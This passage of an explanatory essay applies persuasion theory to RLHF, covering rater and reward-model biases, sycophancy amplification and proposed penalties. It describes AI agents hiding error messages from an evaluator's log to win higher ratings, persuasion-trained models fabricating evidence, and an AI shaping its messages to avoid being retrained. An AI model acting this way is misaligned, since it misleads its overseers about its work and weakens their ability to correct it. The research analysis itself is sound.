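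Rational inattention explains why someone would rely on a cue that is usually right, but it doesn't cover every reason people notice one thing rather than another. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) distinguishes rational inattention from models of salience, in which whatever stands out distorts the receiver's beliefs. Bold text might influence a rater through either mechanism.

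Even a sensible cue can stop being informative when developers select outputs that contain it. Suppose half the questions put to a model are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90 percent of the easy questions correctly and cites a source half the time. It answers 30 percent of the hard ones correctly and cites a source 10 percent of the time. For any given question, answers with and without citations are equally likely to be right.

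At first, the citation is useful to someone who sees a mix of questions. Answers with citations are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others, because most citations appear in answers to easy questions. Raters who notice this pattern may start to prefer cited answers, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score them higher. Suppose the developers then use this reward model for best-of-N selection, and it scores answers only on whether they cite a source.

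| Answers generated per question (N) | Share of selected answers with a citation | Share of cited answers that are right | Share of all selected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 74% | 60% |
| 16 | 91% | 63% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% | 60% |

Selection adds citations without making the answers more accurate. By N = 64, nearly every selected answer has a citation, so citations barely help the rater tell which answers are right. Relying on citations was reasonable for the answers on which she learned to do it, but if she still expects cited answers to be right 80 percent of the time, she overestimates their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

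If cited answers were more likely to be right than uncited answers to the same question, selecting for citations would also improve accuracy, at least until the model ran out of well-supported answers.

### Length, confidence and style

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive answers sounded and found that human annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, began adjusting its rankings for length and formatting. Length had the largest effect. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the adjusted rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can't separate votes for length itself from votes for the useful content that longer answers sometimes contain.

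More recent measurements come from reward models, where researchers can change one feature of an answer and see how the score changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent and performed at or near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on the DeBERTa architecture.

To test for length bias, they used grade school math problems, whose answers can grow longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, they had a language model write three answers: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should rate the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

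All five models failed this test, but not all in the same direction. The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect.

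Length still correlated with reward on a broader set of prompts. On a scale where 1 means longer answers always score higher, the correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for one of the newer ones. These figures are harder to interpret than the math results, because longer answers to open questions may also be better.

Confidence affected the reward models more uniformly. Fein and colleagues compared answers that stated a result with otherwise identical answers that began by admitting uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the admission. When only the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Preferring the more direct of two correct answers is reasonable, but these models often chose directness over correctness. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar result from 2025, in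 which adding a high numerical confidence rating to an answer raised its reward.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with others, and whether this predicted its reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1 percent of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. But for some language models, style accounted for 4 to 16 percent.

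These experiments show which features reward models respond to, but not why. A preference for confident answers could come from hurried raters, from raters who read carefully and like confidence, or from the way the reward model generalizes. The penalty for length in newer models probably comes from developers' attempts to correct the opposite bias. To isolate the effect of limited attention, researchers would have to vary how much time or effort human raters spend on the same answers.

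### Evidence the rater cannot see

An evaluator who examines everything available to her may still miss what matters. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but the evaluator saw it from only one camera angle and couldn't tell whether the hand was holding the ball or was between the ball and the camera.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang, Foote and colleagues, analyzes RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. She infers what probably happened and rates what she saw by how good she expects the hidden events to be. The training method assumes that she saw everything, so with unlimited data it learns a reward for what she believes happened. An AI trained on that reward does best by making good outcomes seem likely to her.

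The main result compares this AI with one that behaves as well as possible by the evaluator's own standards. Sometimes she will rate an AI's behavior as better than it is, and sometimes as worse. On average,

rated quality − true quality = overestimation − underestimation

The AI trained on her ratings has a rated quality at least as high as the ideal AI's, and its true quality is no higher than the ideal AI's. Unless the two AIs tie on both measures, the left side of the equation is therefore larger for the trained AI. So she overestimates the trained AI more than the ideal one, underestimates it less, or both.

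In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log its evaluator reads. Suppose an honest installation succeeds 60 percent of the time and any failure leaves an error in the log. If the agent suppresses errors, it succeeds only 50 percent of the time, but the log is always clean. The evaluator rates a log with errors 0. She thinks a clean log means a 90 percent chance of success, so she rates it 0.9.

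| Agent's behavior | True success rate | Average rating | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hides errors | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Training on these ratings favors hiding the errors, although more installations then fail. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The term means that the AI's behavior produces false beliefs and that training rewards this behavior; it doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive anyone. More time to study the log wouldn't help the evaluator, because the log omits the errors.

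Less underestimation can be an improvement, since it means the evaluator recognizes more of the good work the AI does. It becomes a problem if the AI sacrifices useful work to show her more of what it is doing, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. A child who is supposed to vacuum the house might follow his parents around and clean whichever room they are in. They see more of his work, but the house gets no cleaner and he is in their way.

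The analysis assumes that the evaluator can judge everything she sees and has consistent preferences. Real raters often have incomplete evidence and too little time to read it. Later experiments measured how often trained models misled raters who had limited time.

### Fatigue and strain

A rater's attention may also depend on her working conditions. The tired raters in the earlier example picked at random, but fatigue would do more damage if it made raters favor a particular kind of answer.

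Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could have this effect. Suppose rested raters prefer an accurate answer to a soothing one 55 percent of the time, and raters under strain only 20 percent. If raters are under strain in 30 percent of comparisons, the soothing answer wins about 56 percent of all comparisons.

If many raters work under the same conditions, their errors may be correlated, so a large number of ratings contains less independent information than it seems to. Checks for disagreement among raters could miss the problem, since people under the same strain may agree.

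Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways that psychological strain could affect the ratings. Workers might move between reviewing harmful material and comparing ordinary answers, carrying the effects of one task into the other, or the comparisons might include distressing material. Most public evidence of this strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less about workers who compare AI answers.

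Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they have not yet tested their framework on rater data. Part of the plan is to look for features such as strong emotional validation in the answers of publicly available models. Finding these features wouldn't establish that strained raters caused them. A direct test would need to compare the same raters' choices under different conditions, but preference datasets usually don't record workload, breaks or what raters had seen beforehand.

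## Does persuasion theory describe training on ratings?

A prosecutor plans around a judge's bias on purpose, while a training algorithm only adjusts a model's parameters to raise a score. Applying results about prosecutors to language models therefore takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's outputs act as signals about their own quality, because raters have little else to go on.
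2. Raters misread some of these signals in a stable direction.
3. Training makes highly rated outputs more common, whether or not anyone knows why raters prefer them.
4. Training therefore moves outputs toward whatever the misreading rewards.

Training on ratings also differs from the theory in several ways. Some weaken the conclusion, and others make the problem worse than the theory predicts.

### Outputs as signals

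In persuasion theory's terms, the state can be whether a language model's answer is correct. The signal is the rule that sets how likely the model is to produce each text when it is right and when it is wrong. This signal is informative if the model cites sources mostly when it is right, but not if it always cites them.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies persuasion theory to AI systems' assurances that they followed a user's instructions. It argues that RLHF selects text that makes users believe the system complied, and that Bayesian persuasion describes the result better than models in which messages end up carrying no information.

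The analogy is incomplete because training can make answers better, whereas a prosecutor can't change whether defendants are guilty. Suppose a Bayesian rater approves an answer when she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be right. If the model is right 30 percent of the time, persuasion can win approval for at most 60 percent of its answers. Raising its accuracy to 40 percent raises that limit to 80 percent, so training can also increase approval by improving the answers. But once the model is right half the time, she will approve everything without any evidence, and further accuracy won't increase approval. If she instead needed to be 90 percent sure, greater accuracy would keep raising the limit until the model was right 90 percent of the time.

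The premise that raters err in a stable direction holds for some biases but not others. Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels moved toward them, and all five reward models in one test scored confident answers higher than hesitant ones. A habit of choosing the second answer is just as stable, but a model can't exploit it if the order is random, because a bias affects training only if it favors a feature the model can vary.

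### Learning a bias from choices alone

Standard persuasion theory assumes that the sender knows how the receiver thinks, but a training algorithm isn't given a description of the raters' biases. Pan and colleagues show that a sender without this knowledge can do nearly as well by watching what the receiver does, so the theory's results may still apply to training on ratings.

Their sender meets the same conservative receiver T times. In each round he publicly commits to a signal, she gets a message, and he sees how she acts. He knows her prior and her payoffs, but not the weight she gives to evidence (1 − χ in the earlier notation). His regret is the total payoff he loses compared with a sender who knew the weight from the start.

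In their example, the prior is 0.25, the receiver acts when her belief reaches 0.60, and her weight on evidence is 0.70. The correct posterior she needs is

0.25 + (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 0.75

A sender who knew this would aim for posteriors of 0 and 0.75, and the receiver would then act 33 percent of the time (0.25/0.75). A Bayesian receiver would act 42 percent of the time.

A sender who doesn't know the weight has to guess how much evidence is enough, and guessing too low hurts him far more than guessing too high. If he aims for a posterior of 0.80, his success rate falls only from 33 to 31 percent, but if he aims for 0.74, the receiver never acts.

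Pan and colleagues therefore have him search from the cautious side. He starts by assuming the lowest weight at which persuasion is possible, 0.467, which means sending only conclusive evidence. He then raises the assumed weight in steps, testing each value until the favorable message goes out and he sees her response. When she refuses to act, the true weight must lie between the last two values he tried. He goes back to the lower one and squares the step size, so that a step of 1/4 becomes 1/16. In the example, the search goes like this:

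| Step size | Values tested, including the one refused | Remaining range for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.467 to 0.967 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.467 to 0.717 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 0.654 to 0.717 |
| 1/256 | 12 | 0.697 to 0.701 |

After four refusals, the sender can settle on the lower end of the range and succeed 33.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent if he knew the weight exactly.

Each phase of the search adds at most a fixed amount to his regret on average, and he needs very few phases because he squares the step size. His regret therefore grows only as fast as log log T. To base 2, log log T is about 4.3 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion, so a million times as many rounds adds about one phase. A simpler search that halves the range each time risks a refusal at every step, so its regret grows with log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the log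 log T rate in general.

With two states and two actions, the sender doesn't need to know the receiver's prior. He always recommends acting in the good state and gradually recommends it more often in the bad state, until she stops complying. In the example, he can recommend acting in one bad case out of nine. He finds this limit without working out whether it comes from her prior, her bias or both.

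This result supports the premise that training can exploit a bias nobody has identified, although Pan and colleagues study a different situation. They assume one receiver with a fixed bias who always responds to the same evidence in the same way, and they leave noisy feedback as an open problem, whereas training has to work with noisy choices from many people. But the language model trains against a reward model, so it can try thousands of bad guesses without losing a real rater's approval.

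A sender who learns the receiver's bias doesn't necessarily harm her. Pan and colleagues prove that a conservative receiver never does worse on average than if the sender stayed silent, and their proof covers every signal he might try during his search. In the example, suppose she gains 2 by acting in the good state and loses 3 by acting in the bad one. Once he has learned her bias, she earns an average of 0.25 per round, while a Bayesian receiver would earn nothing.

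### Raters who do not know the model's policy

In the theory, the receiver knows the signal, so she knows how often an accusation would be false. A rater sees only a few outputs and doesn't know the model's policy, the rule it uses to produce them. This makes the conclusion worse.

Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator were a perfect Bayesian who knew the policy, her average rating would equal the AI's true quality, even if she saw nothing the AI did. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who knew that it hid them would rate its clean logs 0.5, its true success rate. She would rate an honest agent's clean logs 1 and its logs with errors 0, for an average of 0.6. Hiding errors would therefore lower the agent's average rating. Their evaluator instead rates every clean log 0.9, whether or not the agent hides errors, so hiding them raises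 its average rating.

A reward model also holds the raters' reactions fixed while the language model trains against it. It is like a judge who keeps believing accusations after the prosecutor has changed his investigation without her knowledge. The limit of 60 convictions no longer applies, because it depended on her knowing how he investigated. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of training give raters a chance to adjust, but until then the reward doesn't account for the change in how the language model chooses its outputs.

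A rater might notice that a model has started to sound confident about everything. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a receiver who can see how often each message occurs but not how messages match up with states. The sender's signal is credible if he can't gain by changing it while keeping those frequencies the same. The prosecutor's original investigation is credible in this sense, because if he accused 60 people at random instead, the judge would see the same number of accusations and convict the same number of people. But if careful investigation took any effort, the prosecutor would have a reason to skip it.

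The theory also assumes that the prosecutor reports his findings truthfully. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models in a similar setting without enforcing truthfulness. The models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court and were supposed to use only the evidence on record. Their reward was almost entirely the change in a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10 percent, training the small model Qwen3-4B raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

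After training, nearly all of the arguments made to the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent of those made to a juror who began at 50 percent. In the theory, a receiver who is hard to convince forces the sender to provide better evidence, but here the models made evidence up. This isn't a direct test of conservatism, because the stubborn juror had a low starting belief rather than a tendency to underreact to evidence. But it suggests that skepticism protects a rater only if she can check what she is told.

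### Ratings without stakes

The judge's threshold depends on how much she loses when she makes a mistake. A rater who approves a wrong answer usually loses nothing, because the harm falls on whoever later relies on the model. Results showing that persuasion can't hurt the receiver therefore give users little assurance, even where they hold for the rater.

Without stakes, raters may also respond to something other than quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that how a company recruits them affects which preferences it records. The conclusion would be weaker if raters clicked carelessly, but not if they judged by length or a confident tone.

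Raising the stakes would address only part of this. The survey describes payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that encourage people to report their opinions honestly when nobody can check the right answer, but a rater can honestly report a biased opinion.

### Training without intentions

Persuasion theory assumes a sender who wants something and finds the best signal for getting it, but a training algorithm has no desires and may stop well short of the best signal.

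The lack of intentions matters little to the argument, which needs only a process that makes rewarded outputs more common. When Wei and colleagues asked their trained models whether claims the models had invented were true, the models often said they were. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at spotting the same false claims. The models therefore seem to have invented some claims without being able to tell they were doing so, and training still rewarded them.

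A more serious doubt is whether training reaches the best signal, though it does in a few small examples. Lang and colleagues trained agents on software installation tasks and varied how suspicious the evaluator was of a clean log. The agents switched from hiding errors to leaving them visible at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a case where the receiver always knows the algorithm's current policy. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm observes a number between 0 and 1 and sends the receiver a message about it. She then chooses her best estimate of the number. The algorithm's reward is highest when her estimate equals the number plus a fixed amount, b.

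If b is zero, the algorithm learns to communicate well even when its first messages are meaningless. In the main version of the model, the receiver gets at least 98 percent of the possible benefit. If b is positive, the algorithm never settles. In simulations it uses one message for the high numbers and reports the low ones almost exactly, though it keeps trying to exaggerate them. The receiver keeps adjusting, so the exaggeration never works for long, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of the standard model without commitment.

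Calvano and colleagues give two reasons why this algorithm can't carry out Bayesian persuasion. When it experiments with a message, the receiver doesn't know and so can't react to the change. The algorithm also ignores how sending a message in one state affects what the message is worth in others. The prosecutor's solution depends on accounting for this effect, because each false accusation makes all his accusations less believable.

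These findings weaken the prediction that training will arrive at the signal the theory identifies. They are less reassuring about the direction of training, because the algorithm's signals stay informative in this model only if the receiver constantly revises how she interprets them. A reward model that is fixed throughout a training run doesn't do this. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far training goes.

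### Raters who differ and adapt

Differences among raters can protect them. Suppose half of all judges are conservative, with χ = 0.25, and half neglect base rates, with a = 0.5. The prosecutor doesn't know which kind he faces. If he brings just enough evidence to convince the judges who neglect base rates, he accuses 76 people in 100, but the conservative judges acquit them all, so he averages 38 convictions. If he brings enough to convince both kinds, he gets 53. He therefore brings the stronger evidence, which protects the judges who neglect base rates as long as they make up no more than about 70 percent of all judges.

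The protection disappears if the prosecutor can tell the judges apart. He would average 64 convictions by giving each kind of judge the least evidence that will convince them. A language model may be able to do something similar when a prompt reveals what the user believes. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a harder version, in which the receiver has her own information and the sender must learn how good that information is from her actions.

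Raters might also change their behavior to influence what the model learns. In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) study a receiver who does this. Their example is a business customer who pays an AI company by the token and sometimes rejects its recommendation to continue, so that the company will underestimate how easily it can persuade him. The company can still learn his true beliefs by waiting several rounds before it uses each observation. He cares less about distant payoffs than immediate ones, so a long enough delay leaves him little to gain from deception. The company's average loss from not knowing his beliefs then shrinks in proportion to (log T)²/T, where T is the number of rounds. Someone who rates a small share of a large dataset has even less reason to try to influence the model this way.

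A more realistic adaptation is to grow suspicious. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations about a claim that a user initially considers 50 percent likely. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports a fact. Sometimes it picks the fact at random. Otherwise it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to make something up.

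If the chatbot always flatters a user who assumes it is impartial, she becomes 99 percent sure of the false answer in half of the conversations. This happens much less often if she knows that it may be flattering her and estimates how often from its behavior. She can then become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the rates of flattery she considers possible.

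A chatbot that flattered the informed user in 10 to 50 percent of its replies misled her significantly more often than an impartial one did. More frequent flattery was less effective because she noticed it. The chatbot misled her more effectively when it was limited to true facts, apparently because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions. Suspicion therefore weakens the conclusion overall, but if raters learn to penalize flattery they recognize, training could favor subtler flattery.

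### Testable predictions

If the argument is right, the direction of raters' errors should matter more than how often they err. Suppose careless raters pick the better of two answers only 55 percent of the time because they guess on most comparisons, while more careful raters share a misconception and pick it 48 percent of the time. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the optimization strength λ is 10, the model gives the better answer 88 percent of the time after training on the careless raters' choices, and 31 percent after training on the careful raters' choices. Researchers could test this by adding random errors to one set of ratings and a consistent bias to another, then training a model on each. A positive result would support the argument but not persuasion theory in particular, since the training formula alone predicts it.

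Persuasion theory also implies that some biases should limit exploitation. A model trained on ratings from people who underreact to evidence should give its raters better evidence than a model trained on ratings from people who overreact. To test this, researchers could measure how raters update their beliefs, then train a separate model on each group's ratings. The raters would need evidence that the model can't fabricate, or the experiment might reproduce the result with the stubborn juror.

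Persuasion theory's most distinctive prediction is that outputs will settle just past the raters' approval threshold. Answers that raters reject should almost always be wrong, and answers they approve should be right barely often enough to justify approval. The prediction applies best when raters approve or reject single answers and keep up with changes in the model. In a pairwise comparison, a more convincing answer always has a better chance of winning, so outputs have no fixed threshold to settle at.

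Even with a threshold, training on noisy raters should push outputs further past it. Suppose the judge convicts half the time when her belief in guilt is 0.5 and 88 percent of the time when it is 0.6. The prosecutor wins 30 convictions per 100 defendants if he aims for a belief of 0.5, and 44 if he aims for 0.62, his best target. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) likewise finds that the best signals for a noisy receiver keep her beliefs away from the point where she would change her decision. Li and Lin's company also leaves a margin, because a signal designed for one belief can fail completely with a customer whose belief is slightly different.

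How well the theory holds under such departures from its assumptions is still an open question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* how sensitive Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is to bounded rationality (limits on people's ability to reason), to errors, and to problems with several dimensions. It also asks whether a receiver who knows that an AI is trying to deceive her could get more information out of it, for example by restricting the form its messages can take.

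When the sender is an AI, training can change its goals based on what it has said, a possibility economists rarely have to consider. An AI that knew this might choose its messages partly to avoid being changed. The institute also asks how this would affect debates between AIs, which some researchers propose as a way to help people judge answers they can't check themselves.

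## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

A language model trained on ratings can become far more biased than the people who rated its answers. Shapira and colleagues explain how this happens for sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false belief. Raters who favor agreeable answers produce a reward model that scores agreement higher, and training against that reward model amplifies the bias.

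### A worked example

Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and every possible answer either agrees with the mistake or corrects it. Raters who compare the two kinds pick the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. The starting model agrees only 30 percent of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split means that the reward for agreeing answers is higher by ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(λ × 0.41), which is 1.5 to the power λ. Before training, the model agrees 30 percent of the time, so the odds are 3 to 7. When λ is 1, the odds rise to 4.5 to 7, and the trained model agrees 39 percent of the time. When λ is 5 it agrees 76 percent of the time, and when λ is 10, 96 percent.

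A model that matched the raters' choices would agree 60 percent of the time. Training pushes the rate past 60 percent when λ is about 3, and nothing in the formula stops it there.

| Comparisons in which raters prefer agreement | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 31% | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| 53% | 33% | 44% | 59% | 76% |
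| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% | 76% |

The 53 percent row matches the size of the bias in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, where strain on raters shifts a fifth of the comparisons by 15 percentage points.

In the last column, the reward model picks the best of four answers from the starting model. It picks an agreeing answer unless all four are corrections, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, so here a 51–49 preference produces as many agreeing answers as a 60–40 one. Real answers of each kind also differ in other ways that affect their reward, and these differences would often outweigh a very small preference for agreement.

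### Which features training makes more common

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that covers any feature of an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(λr)) / average of exp(λr)

where r is the reward, and the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with the feature tend to have higher values of exp(λr). Training therefore spreads whatever already goes along with high reward in the starting model's own answers, whether or not it is the reason for the high reward.

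The expression above follows from the training formula. Under that formula, the trained model's average of g is the starting model's average of g × exp(λr), divided by the starting model's average of exp(λr). Subtracting the starting model's average of g gives that expression.

If a share p of the starting model's answers has the feature, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / average of exp(λr)

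where M₁ is the average of exp(λr) among answers with the feature and M₀ is its average among the rest. In the example with λ = 5, M₁ is 7.59, M₀ is 1 and the overall average is 2.98. The change is 0.21 × 6.59 / 2.98 = 0.46, which takes agreement from 30 to 76 percent.

Under weak training the result is simpler, because exp(λr) is then close to 1 + λr. The change is approximately

λ × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

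Weak training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. Shapira and colleagues call this requirement the mean-gap condition. In the example, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.85 percentage points at λ = 0.1, and the exact figure is 0.86.

Best-of-N has its own version. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and the average of g changes by

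N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only the ranking of answers enters this formula, while in training the size of the reward gap matters too.

The result covers any feature, so it also applies to biases unrelated to agreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which annotators favored text to which a language model assigns high probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to word a reply and uses them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of those probabilities, training raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 3, the shares become 78, 17 and 5 percent. The model's wording grows more uniform, and collecting more preference data wouldn't prevent it.

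### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward model can learn which kind of answer raters prefer only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues summarize these comparisons by taking the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then averaging over all such pairs the starting model might produce. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

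Winning most comparisons isn't enough to make the statistic positive. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log odds is −0.09, because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Very weak training would make agreement slightly less common. (This doesn't last. By λ = 1 the model has dropped the bad agreeing answers in favor of the ordinary ones, and agreement rises from 30 to 37 percent.)

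Real choices don't fit the formula exactly. For instance, raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the statistic still predicts a reward gap when the statistic is large compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose that, for every pair, both the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer and the reward model's prediction of that chance are between 10 and 90 percent, and that the prediction is off by 2 percentage points on average. The reward gap is then at least the statistic minus 0.22. A 60–40 preference gives a statistic of 0.41, which is enough to guarantee a gap in this case but would not be if the average error were 4 points.

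Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder and more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the belief, as raters who write their own prompts often will. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from people who write their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from people who judge answers to someone else's, but they haven't tested this.

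On either explanation, raters favor whichever side the user takes. Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions therefore wouldn't remove the bias, since a reward model can still learn to favor agreement with the user.

### When the bias does not grow

A starting model that is confident in the right answer has little agreement to amplify. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula is largest when the model agrees half the time and approaches zero when it almost never or almost always agrees. If the model in the example started out agreeing once in 1,000 answers instead of 30 percent of the time, it would still agree less than 1 percent of the time after training with λ = 5. Confidence doesn't fully protect the model, though, since after training with λ = 10 it would agree 5 percent of the time.

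Amplification can also fail if the very best answers are corrections. Suppose agreeing answers all have a reward of 1. Nine-tenths of corrections have a reward of 0, and the other tenth are excellent and have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers are better on average, so weak training favors them, and at λ = 0.5 agreement rises from 30 to 34 percent. Stronger training favors the excellent corrections, and at λ = 2 agreement falls to 7 percent. Agreement also rises and then falls with best-of-N. It is 59 percent for N = 4 and 1 percent for N = 64.

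Swapping the rewards of the two kinds of answer reverses this pattern, so agreement falls to 26 percent at λ = 0.5 and then rises to 71 percent at λ = 2. A developer who tested a reward model with light training would see sycophancy fall and might not expect heavier training to make it much worse.

These results describe an idealized process. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. The worked example also assumes that raters consider all agreeing answers equally good and all corrections equally good.

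### Reward gaps in existing models

Shapira and colleagues used prompts from SycophancyEval to measure how often reward models favor agreement. The test adds a user's opinion to questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but is "really not sure" about it. In others, the user asks whether the model is sure of an answer it has already given.

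For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward. This share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, the answers written for accuracy had the higher average reward.

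The gap also predicted how behavior would change when Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

This supports the step from reward to behavior, but not the step from raters to reward, because the experiment didn't measure raters' choices. It also didn't control for tone or length, so the gaps may partly reflect style, since answers written to support someone probably sound warmer or more assertive. Not every prompt contained a mistake either. In one, the user asked the model for its favorite color and suggested blue.

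*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people more directly. It examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train four reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time.

They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and showed the pairs to people and to models. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people, a slight preference for less of the feature, and +0.36 for the reward model.

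Part of this difference is arithmetic. A 54.4 percent preference for jargon corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but if two answers differ in nothing else, the reward model will score the one with jargon higher every time. The arithmetic can't explain why people had the opposite preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the features more when nothing else differed.

People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models were similar. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make this bias worse.

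### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses it:

penalty = (1/λ) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is smaller than M₀

In the worked example, M₁/M₀ is 1.5 to the power λ, so the penalty is ln 1.5 at any λ. This exactly cancels the raters' bias, and the model still agrees 30 percent of the time, as it did before training. Among models that agree no more often than that, it is the closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so the penalty stops the amplification with the smallest possible change.

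It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. A model that starts out agreeing with 30 percent of mistakes will still agree with 30 percent afterward, unless the reward already favors corrections.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much compute, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

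The hardest part is detecting agreement. The developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. A model can endorse a belief without saying so, such as by mentioning only the facts that support it. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them, much as it would a rater's. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder ones do.

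### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If raters' bias were the main source of sycophancy, models should become more sycophantic when trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each version.

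Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of their final score. Yang and colleagues think the fine-tuning examples are a larger source than the preference examples, partly because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them.

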